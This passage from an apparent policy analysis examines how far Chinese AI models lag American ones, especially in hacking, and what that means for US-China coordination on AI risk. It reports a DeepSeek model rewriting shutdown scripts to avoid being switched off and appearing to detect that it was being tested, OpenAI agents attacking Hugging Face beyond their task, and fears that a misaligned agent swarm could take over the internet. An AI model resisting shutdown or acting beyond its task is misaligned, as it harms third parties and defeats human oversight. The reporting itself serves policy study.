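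Epoch AI's separate hacking index shows a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. As of August, that made it about level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was probably better at turning flaws into attacks, the skill Z.ai and Anthropic emphasised, than at hacking in general.

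Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could find flaws before attackers had a similar model. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Their head start lasted less than five months, from early April until the date Z.ai planned to release its model's weights.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights in November. Before publishing the weights, the company cut hacking material from the training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

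The model was still very good at hacking. On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new ranges with stronger security measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest range. Anthropic had a better model than Mythos 5 by then, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July.

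Moonshot's precaution may have made the model less capable, but it did not keep the model below the June frontier. Taking over a network depends heavily on planning, programming and persistence, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for ordinary work.

The model's size somewhat limits who can run it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. A teenager with a gaming computer can't run that, but a criminal group or any government could rent the hardware.

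### A Chinese test of a Chinese model

Most of this evidence comes from American and British organisations and concerns hacking. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, tested the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro for biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as hacking. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but the fee did not depend on the results and DeepSeek could not change them.

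V4 Pro trailed both the best closed model and the best open model in all five areas. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks and might make some laboratory work easier for non-experts.

The model showed little ability to copy or improve itself. But in 40 percent of the relevant cases without external guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off. With guardrails, it did so in 12 percent. Concordia AI advises caution about these numbers because the model often appeared to detect that it was being tested.

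Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under attacks that adapted to its responses. Guardrails recovered between 18 and 47 of those points, but downloaded copies can run without them. A Chinese evaluator has now found the same weakness that CAISI found in DeepSeek's models in 2025, and Beijing would have more trouble dismissing this finding as American propaganda.

### How much is distillation?

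If Chinese developers made most of this progress by copying, American companies might be able to slow it by protecting their models better. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models in the American economy. The committees found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". They cite federal investigations that concluded major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American frontier models.

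This is evidence that distillation took place and that the developers tried to hide it, but the finding does not quantify "much". The committees sought documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Those companies can explain why they use Chinese models but have no special knowledge of how the developers trained them. The committees also consulted American AI developers, who have a commercial interest in the answer, and received classified briefings that outsiders cannot check.

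The report is also political. Republicans chaired both committees, and the chairmen's foreword compares Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment and accuses Beijing of "using stolen intelligence to close the gap". But suspicion of Chinese technology is common in both parties, so partisanship is probably a smaller problem than the secrecy of the evidence.

The chairmen also wrote that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. They are right about building attacks, where GLM-5.3 took about four months to approach Mythos Preview. Their claim is less clearly right about hacking in general, where Epoch puts the gap at six to seven months.

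A White House memorandum of 23 April said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but appear comparable on select benchmarks. V4 Pro's results fit that description fairly well, since it did best on well-known tests and worst on unfamiliar ones. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied on 24 April that the claim had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held, and gave the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

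GLM-5.3 makes the White House's account harder to defend. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai would have found it difficult to collect that model's outputs in bulk. Z.ai may have distilled weaker models that were available to the public, but that does not by itself explain how GLM-5.3 nearly matched a stronger one. Z.ai must have added a good deal through its own training or had undocumented help.

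Distillation may still help to explain why the lag has stayed at several months instead of disappearing. A company has to wait until it can use a model before copying it, and then needs time to collect the outputs and train on them. A developer that relied entirely on this method could follow closely but never lead. Stricter American controls on accounts would probably lengthen the lag for such a developer, but would have less effect on one that could already train models like GLM-5.3.

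### Chips and the time between releases

The shortage of chips is the main reason to doubt that Chinese developers can keep up. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacked both the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data that a competitive frontier model needs (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). Events over the following months counted against his view. In October, Bloomberg credited Chinese researchers with adapting models to domestic hardware and questioned whether export controls were working.

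Chinese companies had also used Nvidia's chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

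Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The delay could be shorter if licences, exemptions or weak enforcement leave Moonshot with some of that access.

Even if the forecast is right, doubling the time between releases would not necessarily double the lag. Suppose each new Moonshot model is five months behind the frontier at release, and the frontier advances steadily. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its newest model is five to 11 months behind, or eight on average. If it releases one every year, the range is five to 17 months and the average is 11. The average lag grows by three months, or by more if the new models are also further behind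 at release.

Moonshot can also improve a model between major releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out just over three months after Kimi K3 and, according to Franzen, was the same model with further training. The upgrade reached the level of Mythos 5 on the British ranges. Further training also needs chips, but it spares Moonshot from building a new model from scratch.

If one Chinese developer falls behind, others can take its place. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. During 2026 the best Chinese model for hacking came from Z.ai in June, Moonshot in July, Z.ai again in August and probably Moonshot again in October. A rule that delays all Chinese developers would lengthen China's lag, but one that mainly hurts Moonshot might hardly change it.

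The effects of the November rule will take months to appear, since Chinese companies may already have trained their next models on rented chips. The rule could plausibly leave Chinese models somewhat further behind American ones in 2027, but it seems much less likely to stop them from reaching the level that American models had in late 2026.

Chinese models may not stay open as they improve. The House committees note reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If the best Chinese models became closed, their developers could control misuse more easily, but foreign governments would find the models harder to test.

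### The lag and the level at the end of 2026

The dates below are the release dates of the Chinese models, except in the first two rows, which give the period of the measurement.

| 2026 | Measure | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Preference ratings, Stanford | Dola-Seed-2.0 | 2.7 percent, or very roughly five months |
| January to May | General index, Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, mostly Chinese | Four months |
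| April | General ability, CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months |
| April | Short hacking tasks, UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five months |
| June | General ability, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Six months |
| June | Hacking, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four months |
| June | Short hacking tasks and ranges, UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Four and nearly seven months |
| July | General index, scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 6.1 months |
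| August | Building attacks, Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | About four months |
| August | Hacking index, Barry | GLM-5.3 | Six to seven months |
| September | LiveBench, Bloomberg Intelligence | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 percent |
| October | New cyber ranges, UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Four months, or five until the weights came out |

The tests differ too much for the rows to form a trend. UK AISI's estimates are the best guide to change over time, and they suggest the lag in hacking shortened between 2025 and mid-2026 and then stayed about the same. CAISI's estimate of the general lag fell from eight months to six between V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but this may reflect a better model from a different company more than a national trend.

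The level of capability rose much more clearly. In June the best open-weight Chinese model stalled about a third of the way through an attack on a simulated network with no defenders. In July another model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and by October a third model could match Mythos 5 on networks with better security. The best ExploitBench score for a Chinese model rose from 24 percent to 54 percent in two months, if Z.ai's own figure is right.

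There were also signs of the change in real attacks. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A year earlier, the hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude, and Anthropic was able to close their accounts.

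## How rising Chinese capability changes each government's reasons to coordinate

In June 2026 the US government made an American company withdraw its two best models. It could not do the same with Chinese models that anyone could download, which is its main reason for talking to the Chinese government. The Chinese government has a different problem, which is that the models best able to break into its networks are American and it cannot buy them. Both governments also have reasons to refuse an agreement, and some of these have grown stronger as Chinese models have improved.

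### What American rules cannot reach

Anthropic introduced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw both, and they returned only on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials had found capabilities like those that led to the Anthropic order.

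Washington could take no similar action against GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai announced six weeks after Anthropic's models came back. A rule that binds only American companies can therefore keep a given hacking ability away from criminals for about the length of the lag, which is four to seven months according to British tests. To keep it from them longer, Washington needs Chinese developers to withhold dangerous models.

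*Red Lines*, a June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, makes the fullest American case for worrying about how capable Chinese models are, rather than how far they lag behind American ones. Its author, Daniel Remler, had worked in the State Department office that Seth Center led during the Geneva talks. Remler thinks officials who watch the lag grow complacent when it widens and defeatist when it narrows, without learning what Chinese models can now do. Remler also warned that a Chinese model too weak for autonomous hacking in early 2026 might be capable of it by the end of the year. In July, Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network.

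American officials knew little about these models. When Remler was writing, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese systems. Even less was known about their biological risks. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of parts of the report, includes Remler's complaint that the most rigorous studies of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon had excluded Chinese models. One study from February 2026 tested only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Yet DeepSeek's R1, by then a year old, had scored 38.6 percent on the text questions in a test of practical virology, compared with a human average of 22.6 percent.

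Remler's main remedy is to assess Chinese models faster. The Commerce Department would publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, and would share any classified parts with American agencies and suitable allies within 96 hours. Congress would fund this by giving CAISI $10 million to $20 million a year for its work on China.

CAISI is already closer to that pace than Remler suggests. It published its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro a week after the model's release, and its joint report with Britain on Kimi K3 took about as long. The harder problem is that an assessment published after the weights can warn people about a model but can't stop anyone from obtaining it. The agencies reported on Kimi K3 before its weights were published only because Moonshot sold access to the model first and gave itself up to 11 days to release the weights. Washington can't count on that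 interval unless Chinese developers agree to it or Beijing requires it.

Tests of released models also reveal nothing about a company's unreleased models, how well it protects them or what went wrong in training. Under Amodei's plan for American companies, the embedded evaluators would examine training as well as finished models and report incidents. American officials have no comparable access to Chinese laboratories and would probably need Beijing's consent to get it.

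Even so, *Red Lines* does not recommend talks with China. Remler proposes monthly meetings with nine friendly governments, including Taiwan's, a standing process for joint action against Chinese developers, and tighter export controls. These proposals reflect Remler's belief that the most serious risks come from the Chinese party-state, which can use the models for espionage, influence and war. If that is right, Beijing is a poor partner for reducing those risks. But if the more urgent danger is a criminal with a downloaded model, the Chinese government is one of the few bodies able to help. There is evidence for both views. Anthropic blamed state-sponsored hackers for the 2025 attacks that used Claude, while nobody has shown that a government was behind the 2026 attacks on South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model.

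### Can the United States slow down alone?

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. More signed later. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI systems. The blogger Mowshowitz endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stressed that it did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

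The signatories' reasoning also applies to China, because they wrote that each company "and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. Axios described the companies' side of this problem in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By the same reasoning, a government would slow down only if its rival did too. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, drew that conclusion in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) and urged the two governments to discuss pacing at their September talks.

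In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and during the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, between March and September 2027, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. If Chinese models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, they would reach the same capability between July 2027 and April 2028. These dates depend on two forecasts both being right, and a swarm capable of such damage would not necessarily cause it. But the possibility gives American officials a reason to care how carefully Chinese companies test their agents.

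In November Amodei turned to legislation. The second essay set out five principles for a US law:

- companies must assess the risks of their models
- outsiders test the models and audit the companies
- evaluators work inside the companies
- speed limits prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- companies pace the frontier as a whole

This plan includes the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants Washington to seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he praised the White House for agreeing to the incident channel.

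None of the five principles would bind a Chinese company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers this objection by arguing that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei therefore asks Congress to pass three bills that would tighten chip controls.

Supporters of pacing disagree about why China matters. According to the letter, a slowdown requires other countries to join. In Amodei's view, chip controls can protect the American lead during a modest slowdown, and an agreement with Beijing would be a welcome addition. The newsletter article *America First* goes further, assuming that only the United States can produce a frontier model and examining whether the country could pace AI progress alone.

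American companies have slowed down without waiting for China. Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, by six weeks for its next model, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead and a third of a four-month one. A company can give up that much time once, but not for every new model without help from chip controls or Beijing. One country acting alone could not sustain the many years of caution that Lifland thinks necessary.

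David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but their smaller competitors cannot. VandeHei and Allen quote his objection that a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but that these costs would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

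In 2025 Sacks used DeepSeek's success to argue for lighter regulation. His quoted objection this time did not mention China, but China is relevant to it because people often make custom models by adapting open weights, and the strongest open weights are Chinese. A law that covered only the largest American developers would spare the small firms Sacks is worried about, but it would also miss many of the Chinese-derived models that American businesses run.

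### Washington's reasons to refuse

The most common American objection to a slowdown is that China would use the time to catch up. Leavy (2026) made this case in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the online magazine UnHerd, and cited President Trump's posts in support. On the morning of Xi's visit in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same.

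Military commanders worry more specifically about China's use of AI in war. Admiral Sam Paparo, who leads American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in April that China's military was already using AI to strengthen its fighting power. He thought the Chinese saw its value for finding targets and working out an enemy's intentions (The Washington Times, 2026). In a war over Taiwan, better Chinese targeting would endanger American ships however good American targeting was, so the worry is about China's absolute capability as well as how far it trails the United States. This worry still tends to make officials less willing to cooperate, because they expect anything that helps Chinese AI to help the Chinese military.

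Other Americans doubt that China would keep a bargain. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence research organisation, argue that China has long taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid enforcement. They expect AI rules, especially ones that China proposes, to put the United States at a disadvantage.

That record matters more for a limit on the pace of development than for a promise to report AI incidents. As with a trade rule, each side gains by quietly breaking such a limit, and the other may not notice for months. A government that hid an incident would avoid embarrassment but would not gain a better model. Dodge and Hochberg's argument is therefore a good reason to demand verification before any joint slowdown, but a weaker reason to refuse a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei, who favours coordination,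 also names verification as one of its main difficulties.

The third American reason is that withholding chips seems to work better than talking. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation to Geneva with Center, was Anthropic's head of national security policy by December 2025. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that frontier AI depends on energy, talent and computing power, and that China meaningfully lagged only in computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* explains why that shortage might decide the race. Training GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 specialised chips, and experts estimate that training a leading model could take millions by 2030. Anthropic's paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028 concludes that America's main task is to avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

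If these people are right, chips are both what China most needs and America's best means of pressure, and Washington would lose that pressure by trading them away. This helps to explain why "chips for safety" failed in 2024 and why it has few American supporters now. But the Trump administration has not followed this logic consistently. It let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China in return for a share of the revenue.

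Chip controls mainly affect how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. They may delay a Chinese model from reaching a dangerous level, but they did not prevent it in 2026, and officials who rely on them still need a plan for when it happens. Washington could withhold chips and talk at the same time, as Amodei proposes, if Beijing is willing to talk on those terms.

### American models that China cannot obtain

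In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to organisations that would use it to repair their own software through Project Glasswing, citing a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that such models could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security.

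To Beijing, this meant that an American company was deciding who would have time to prepare. Anthropic does not sell its models in China. Chinese banks and power companies got some indirect protection, because repairs to browsers and operating systems used worldwide protect Chinese users too. Software used mainly in China would have gained much less. JPMorganChase wrote in its assessment of the rivalry that models like Mythos could widen the capability gap between countries "overnight" and put civilian systems on the front line.

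Chinese officials also had to consider who else might be using such a model. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security had accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps the country's standard time. Anyone in Beijing who believed the accusation would assume American spies had the new model or would soon get it.

The June order made it illegal for any foreigner to use the withdrawn models, inside or outside the United States, according to a guest on ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about Chinese technology. Anthropic could not easily check every user's nationality, so serving even American customers became very hard, and the company's own foreign staff presumably lost access. The order affected American allies as much as it affected China, which suggests that China was not its particular target. But it showed that Washington could cut the rest of the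 world off from a leading model within days.

Many Chinese readers would have recognised the pattern. *Beijing Cultural Review*, which commissioned the translation of *Red Lines*, said in its preface that the United States had turned widely used software and services into weapons, and gave the restrictions on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine as an example. Huxiu republished the piece in September.

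China's first response was to catch up. Now that Chinese defenders can use GLM-5.3, Beijing has less need to bargain for access to American hacking models than it did in April. That need would grow again if American models made another large advance.

Chinese progress does little, however, to reduce China's exposure to accidents involving American AI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. If American agents broke into a Chinese hospital or stock exchange in the same way, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was dealing with a malfunction or an attack by the US government, and only Americans could tell it which. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed something along these lines, with the two countries notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

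### Chinese models inside China

Chinese models probably expose more people to risk in China than anywhere else. In March 2026, millions of Chinese users connected models such as Qwen to OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate software on its own, according to *Red Lines*. Within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1, more than 20 industrial companies owned by the central government, including the oil company Sinopec, had begun building it into their work. CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than those running on American models, a weakness that matters more at an oil company than in everyday tasks such as booking restaurants.

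At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of danger and respond to emergencies. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, contains the first article on AI in a Chinese statute. The article commits the state to improving risk monitoring and safety supervision, and to supporting AI research, computing infrastructure and wider use of AI. It sets no capability threshold above which a developer must test a model or keep its weights private.

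Remler sees Chinese AI regulation as a tool of political control that has little to do with safety as Western governments understand it. This fairly describes the content rules, and the official safety framework does list challenges to the social order among its risks. But the framework also covers loss of control and pathogens, and Chinese evaluators test for both, which Remler's view does not explain.

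Beijing can regulate its own developers without American help, so domestic risk is only a modest reason to coordinate. But Americans could usefully share their experience. The US AI Action Plan treats American models as a preview of what China will soon have, and Beijing can use them the same way. If Chinese agents trail American ones by four to seven months, an American accident in June is a warning of what a Chinese company might face between October and January. A detailed private account of the Hugging Face attack could be more useful to a Chinese regulator than any general principle about human control. As the lag shrinks, regulators have less time to act on such warnings.

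### Standing abroad

China also gains from looking responsible. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing presents the body to developing countries as a way to share AI rather than let a few American companies dominate it. At the White House in September, Xi said that both countries had a duty to keep AI under human control, which closely matched what speakers at the UN Security Council had said the day before. Trump had told the General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, so Xi could look responsible by comparison without conceding anything.

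Reputation gives Beijing a good reason to attend talks and propose principles, but a much weaker reason to accept inspections or limits, which few of the new organisation's members are asking for. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way of denying countries technology. Since China now has its own organisation, it can also win credit for cooperation whether or not Washington takes part.

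### Beijing's reasons to refuse

The first Chinese objection is that an agreement could keep China in second place permanently. A joint pause would preserve the US lead, so it benefits the United States more. If the United States also keeps its chip controls, its companies would end the pause with their advantage in computing power intact or larger. Parrack put that advantage at about nine to one.

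This is close to what Amodei has offered. The Chinese party newspaper Global Times objected to the September essay, and Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported the criticism in *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026). Global Times is often harsher than Chinese diplomats, so its tone is not a reliable guide to what Beijing would accept. But similar complaints came from outside China. In a letter to Singapore's Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser wrote that it was unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and expect it to negotiate. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war and noted that Amodei had called his own position on China "hawkish".

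Leavy called the same essay a gift to China. Leavy objects to slowing American companies, while the Chinese critics object to restricting Chinese ones. An offer that combines the two is hard to win support for in either Washington or Beijing, though each part is meant to make the other acceptable to Americans.

Beijing's suspicion also has a history. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, from about 2022, American concern about the misuse of AI in general narrowed to concern about China. US policy then combined helping American companies race ahead with slowing China down. Chinese officials who remember this may see a request to slow down for safety's sake as another attempt, like the chip controls, to hold China back. Looser chip controls were among China's main requests at Geneva and again among Xi's in September 2026.

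A second objection is that cooperation would expose Chinese laboratories to US restrictions. In *Red Lines*, Remler wants the US government's regular reports on Chinese AI to inform export controls, investment screening and other restrictions. A developer that discussed a weakness with CAISI could be supplying evidence for its own blacklisting, and Washington has already blacklisted Z.ai. Giving evaluators an employee's access would increase the risk, because they could see the training data, which would contain any proof of distillation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have reported attempts to distil their models, and Remler says they named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

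The Chinese government was already worried about leaks. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information.

Beijing's third objection concerns open-weight models, which win Chinese companies users abroad. The *Beijing Cultural Review* preface presents the spread of these models as a challenge to American control over the world's digital infrastructure. They have also proved useful for defence. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, safeguards on closed American models stopped his staff from using those models to fight back, so they used an open Chinese model instead. This is a better argument against limits on open release than anything in China's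 official plans, although it is only one incident and American companies could solve the problem by giving trusted defenders fuller access.

Even Anthropic, an American advocate of pacing, said in July that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to the programmer Willison, although it did want a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Chinese developers have begun to restrain themselves, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 and Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Beijing has reportedly considered limits too. Beijing may therefore be willing to limit open release when it sees a Chinese interest in doing so, but it would find this much harder to do at Washington's request.

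### What each government would probably want

The table puts these reasons together for four combinations of lag and level. A low level means models cannot yet do serious harm with little human help. The preferences are inferences from the evidence, and neither government has stated its position in these terms.

| | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide lag** | Washington extends its lead and agrees only to rules that cost it nothing. Beijing asks for chips and refuses limits. | Washington can afford to slow down alone, withholds chips and asks China to be careful with open release. Beijing wants warning of American accidents and refuses any freeze. |
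| **Narrow lag** | Washington competes harder. Beijing keeps catching up and sees little need for a deal. | Washington wants an incident channel, and limits on both sides if it can check them. Beijing accepts talks between equals but resists inspection. |

The Biden years fit the top left cell fairly well, except that Biden's officials asked for talks on the risks of advanced AI when they believed China was years behind. They seem to have been thinking ahead, or worrying about American models as much as Chinese ones.

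In 2025 China's lag was narrower than Washington had expected, the level of capability was still low, and the two governments held no AI talks, as the bottom left cell predicts. But Washington approved H200 sales to China that December, which a government determined to compete harder would not have done. Beijing also proposed joint emergency responses that July, which is hard to reconcile with seeing no need for a deal, unless it made the proposals mainly for an audience in developing countries.

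The period between Mythos Preview in April 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August comes closest to the top right cell, but only for building attacks. Washington did not publicly ask for Chinese restraint during those months. Its most forceful act was to block foreigners' access to two American models.

The situation at the end of 2026 belongs in the bottom right cell if a six-month gap counts as narrow. The September agreement on an incident channel fits that cell, but Trump's wish to leave AI exactly where it is does not, at least if he meant it to rule out limits on both sides. Six months is also not obviously narrow. Because it is short compared with the two or three years that Schmidt assumed in 2024 but long compared with a 90-day pause, officials can choose whichever row suits the policy they already prefer.

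Some of the changes listed in the table as effects of Chinese progress may have had another cause. Both reasons Amodei gave in September for slowing down concerned American AI, and the capabilities behind the June order were also American. OpenAI's agents caused the incident that best shows why Beijing might want a hotline. The two governments might have wanted an incident channel in 2026 even if Chinese models had still been two years behind.

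## Channels proposed outside government, and the precedents behind them

The American and Chinese governments held no formal talks on AI risk for two years after the Geneva meeting of May 2024. Scientists, scholars and former officials from the two countries kept meeting, and some proposed channels their governments could use, from an emergency line to joint research. The governments agreed on an incident channel in September 2026. Most of the proposals borrow from the Cold War or from earlier US-China arrangements, some of which failed in the crises they were meant to handle.

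### Two long-running unofficial dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior computer scientists and governance scholars from China and the West. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, started the series in 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. It had held five meetings by April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Each produced a joint statement:

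| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Tracking of AI incidents, independent audits and more spending on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Bans on AI that can copy or improve itself without approval, seek power, deceive its creators, or help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers and research on verification |
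| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety tests, and red lines that outsiders can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The 2023 signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024).

The London statement came less than two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in full. The signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wrote that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, and asked for cross-border arrangements to share signs of AI-enabled attacks. They also wanted a legal agreement under which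 a dangerous level of hacking ability would trigger testing and a delayed release, especially for open-weight models. Prominent Chinese scientists therefore supported limits on open release, although Beijing promotes it.

The statements do not bind the signatories' employers. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, as a signatory of the Beijing red lines. In August 2026 his company announced GLM-5.3, which can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, signed the Venice statement, which asked developers to show that their systems would not cross red lines like the Beijing ones. Anthropic's models were better at hacking than GLM-5.3.

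The other long-running series, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, deals more with military matters. It began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Nine rounds took place before March 2024, and the pace was about one every six months both before and after that date, so DeepSeek's success and the trade war do not seem to have slowed the talks. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes their survival to mutual interest, despite little trust between the two sides.

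Participants in the talks have produced parallel glossaries of AI terms and agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear decisions, according to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*. Members of both delegations also wrote about military AI in Sisson, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, and about AI risks from terrorists and criminals in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the talks with helping to prepare the Geneva meeting. Biden and Xi made a similar statement about nuclear decisions at Lima, although their governments had their own reasons for making it.

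Newer dialogues are more specialised. American and Chinese experts met in Beijing in November 2025 to discuss biosecurity, and the meeting's two organisers issued a joint statement on preventing misuse of biotechnology. One of the organisers was NTI, an American group that works on nuclear and biological threats. Shortly before the May 2026 summit, three American researchers went to China to discuss loss of control over AI. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) report that they found a basis for structured talks.

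### What the two sides might discuss

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared 44 official and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in the original languages and rated how far the two countries' views of AI risks and governance overlapped. They found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms.

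Shared wording is weak evidence that talks would succeed. The study appeared before either country published its July 2025 national plan, and governments can use the same term for different things. Kimmel points out in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that when Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI in July 2026, he could have meant protecting users or protecting China from foreign technology.

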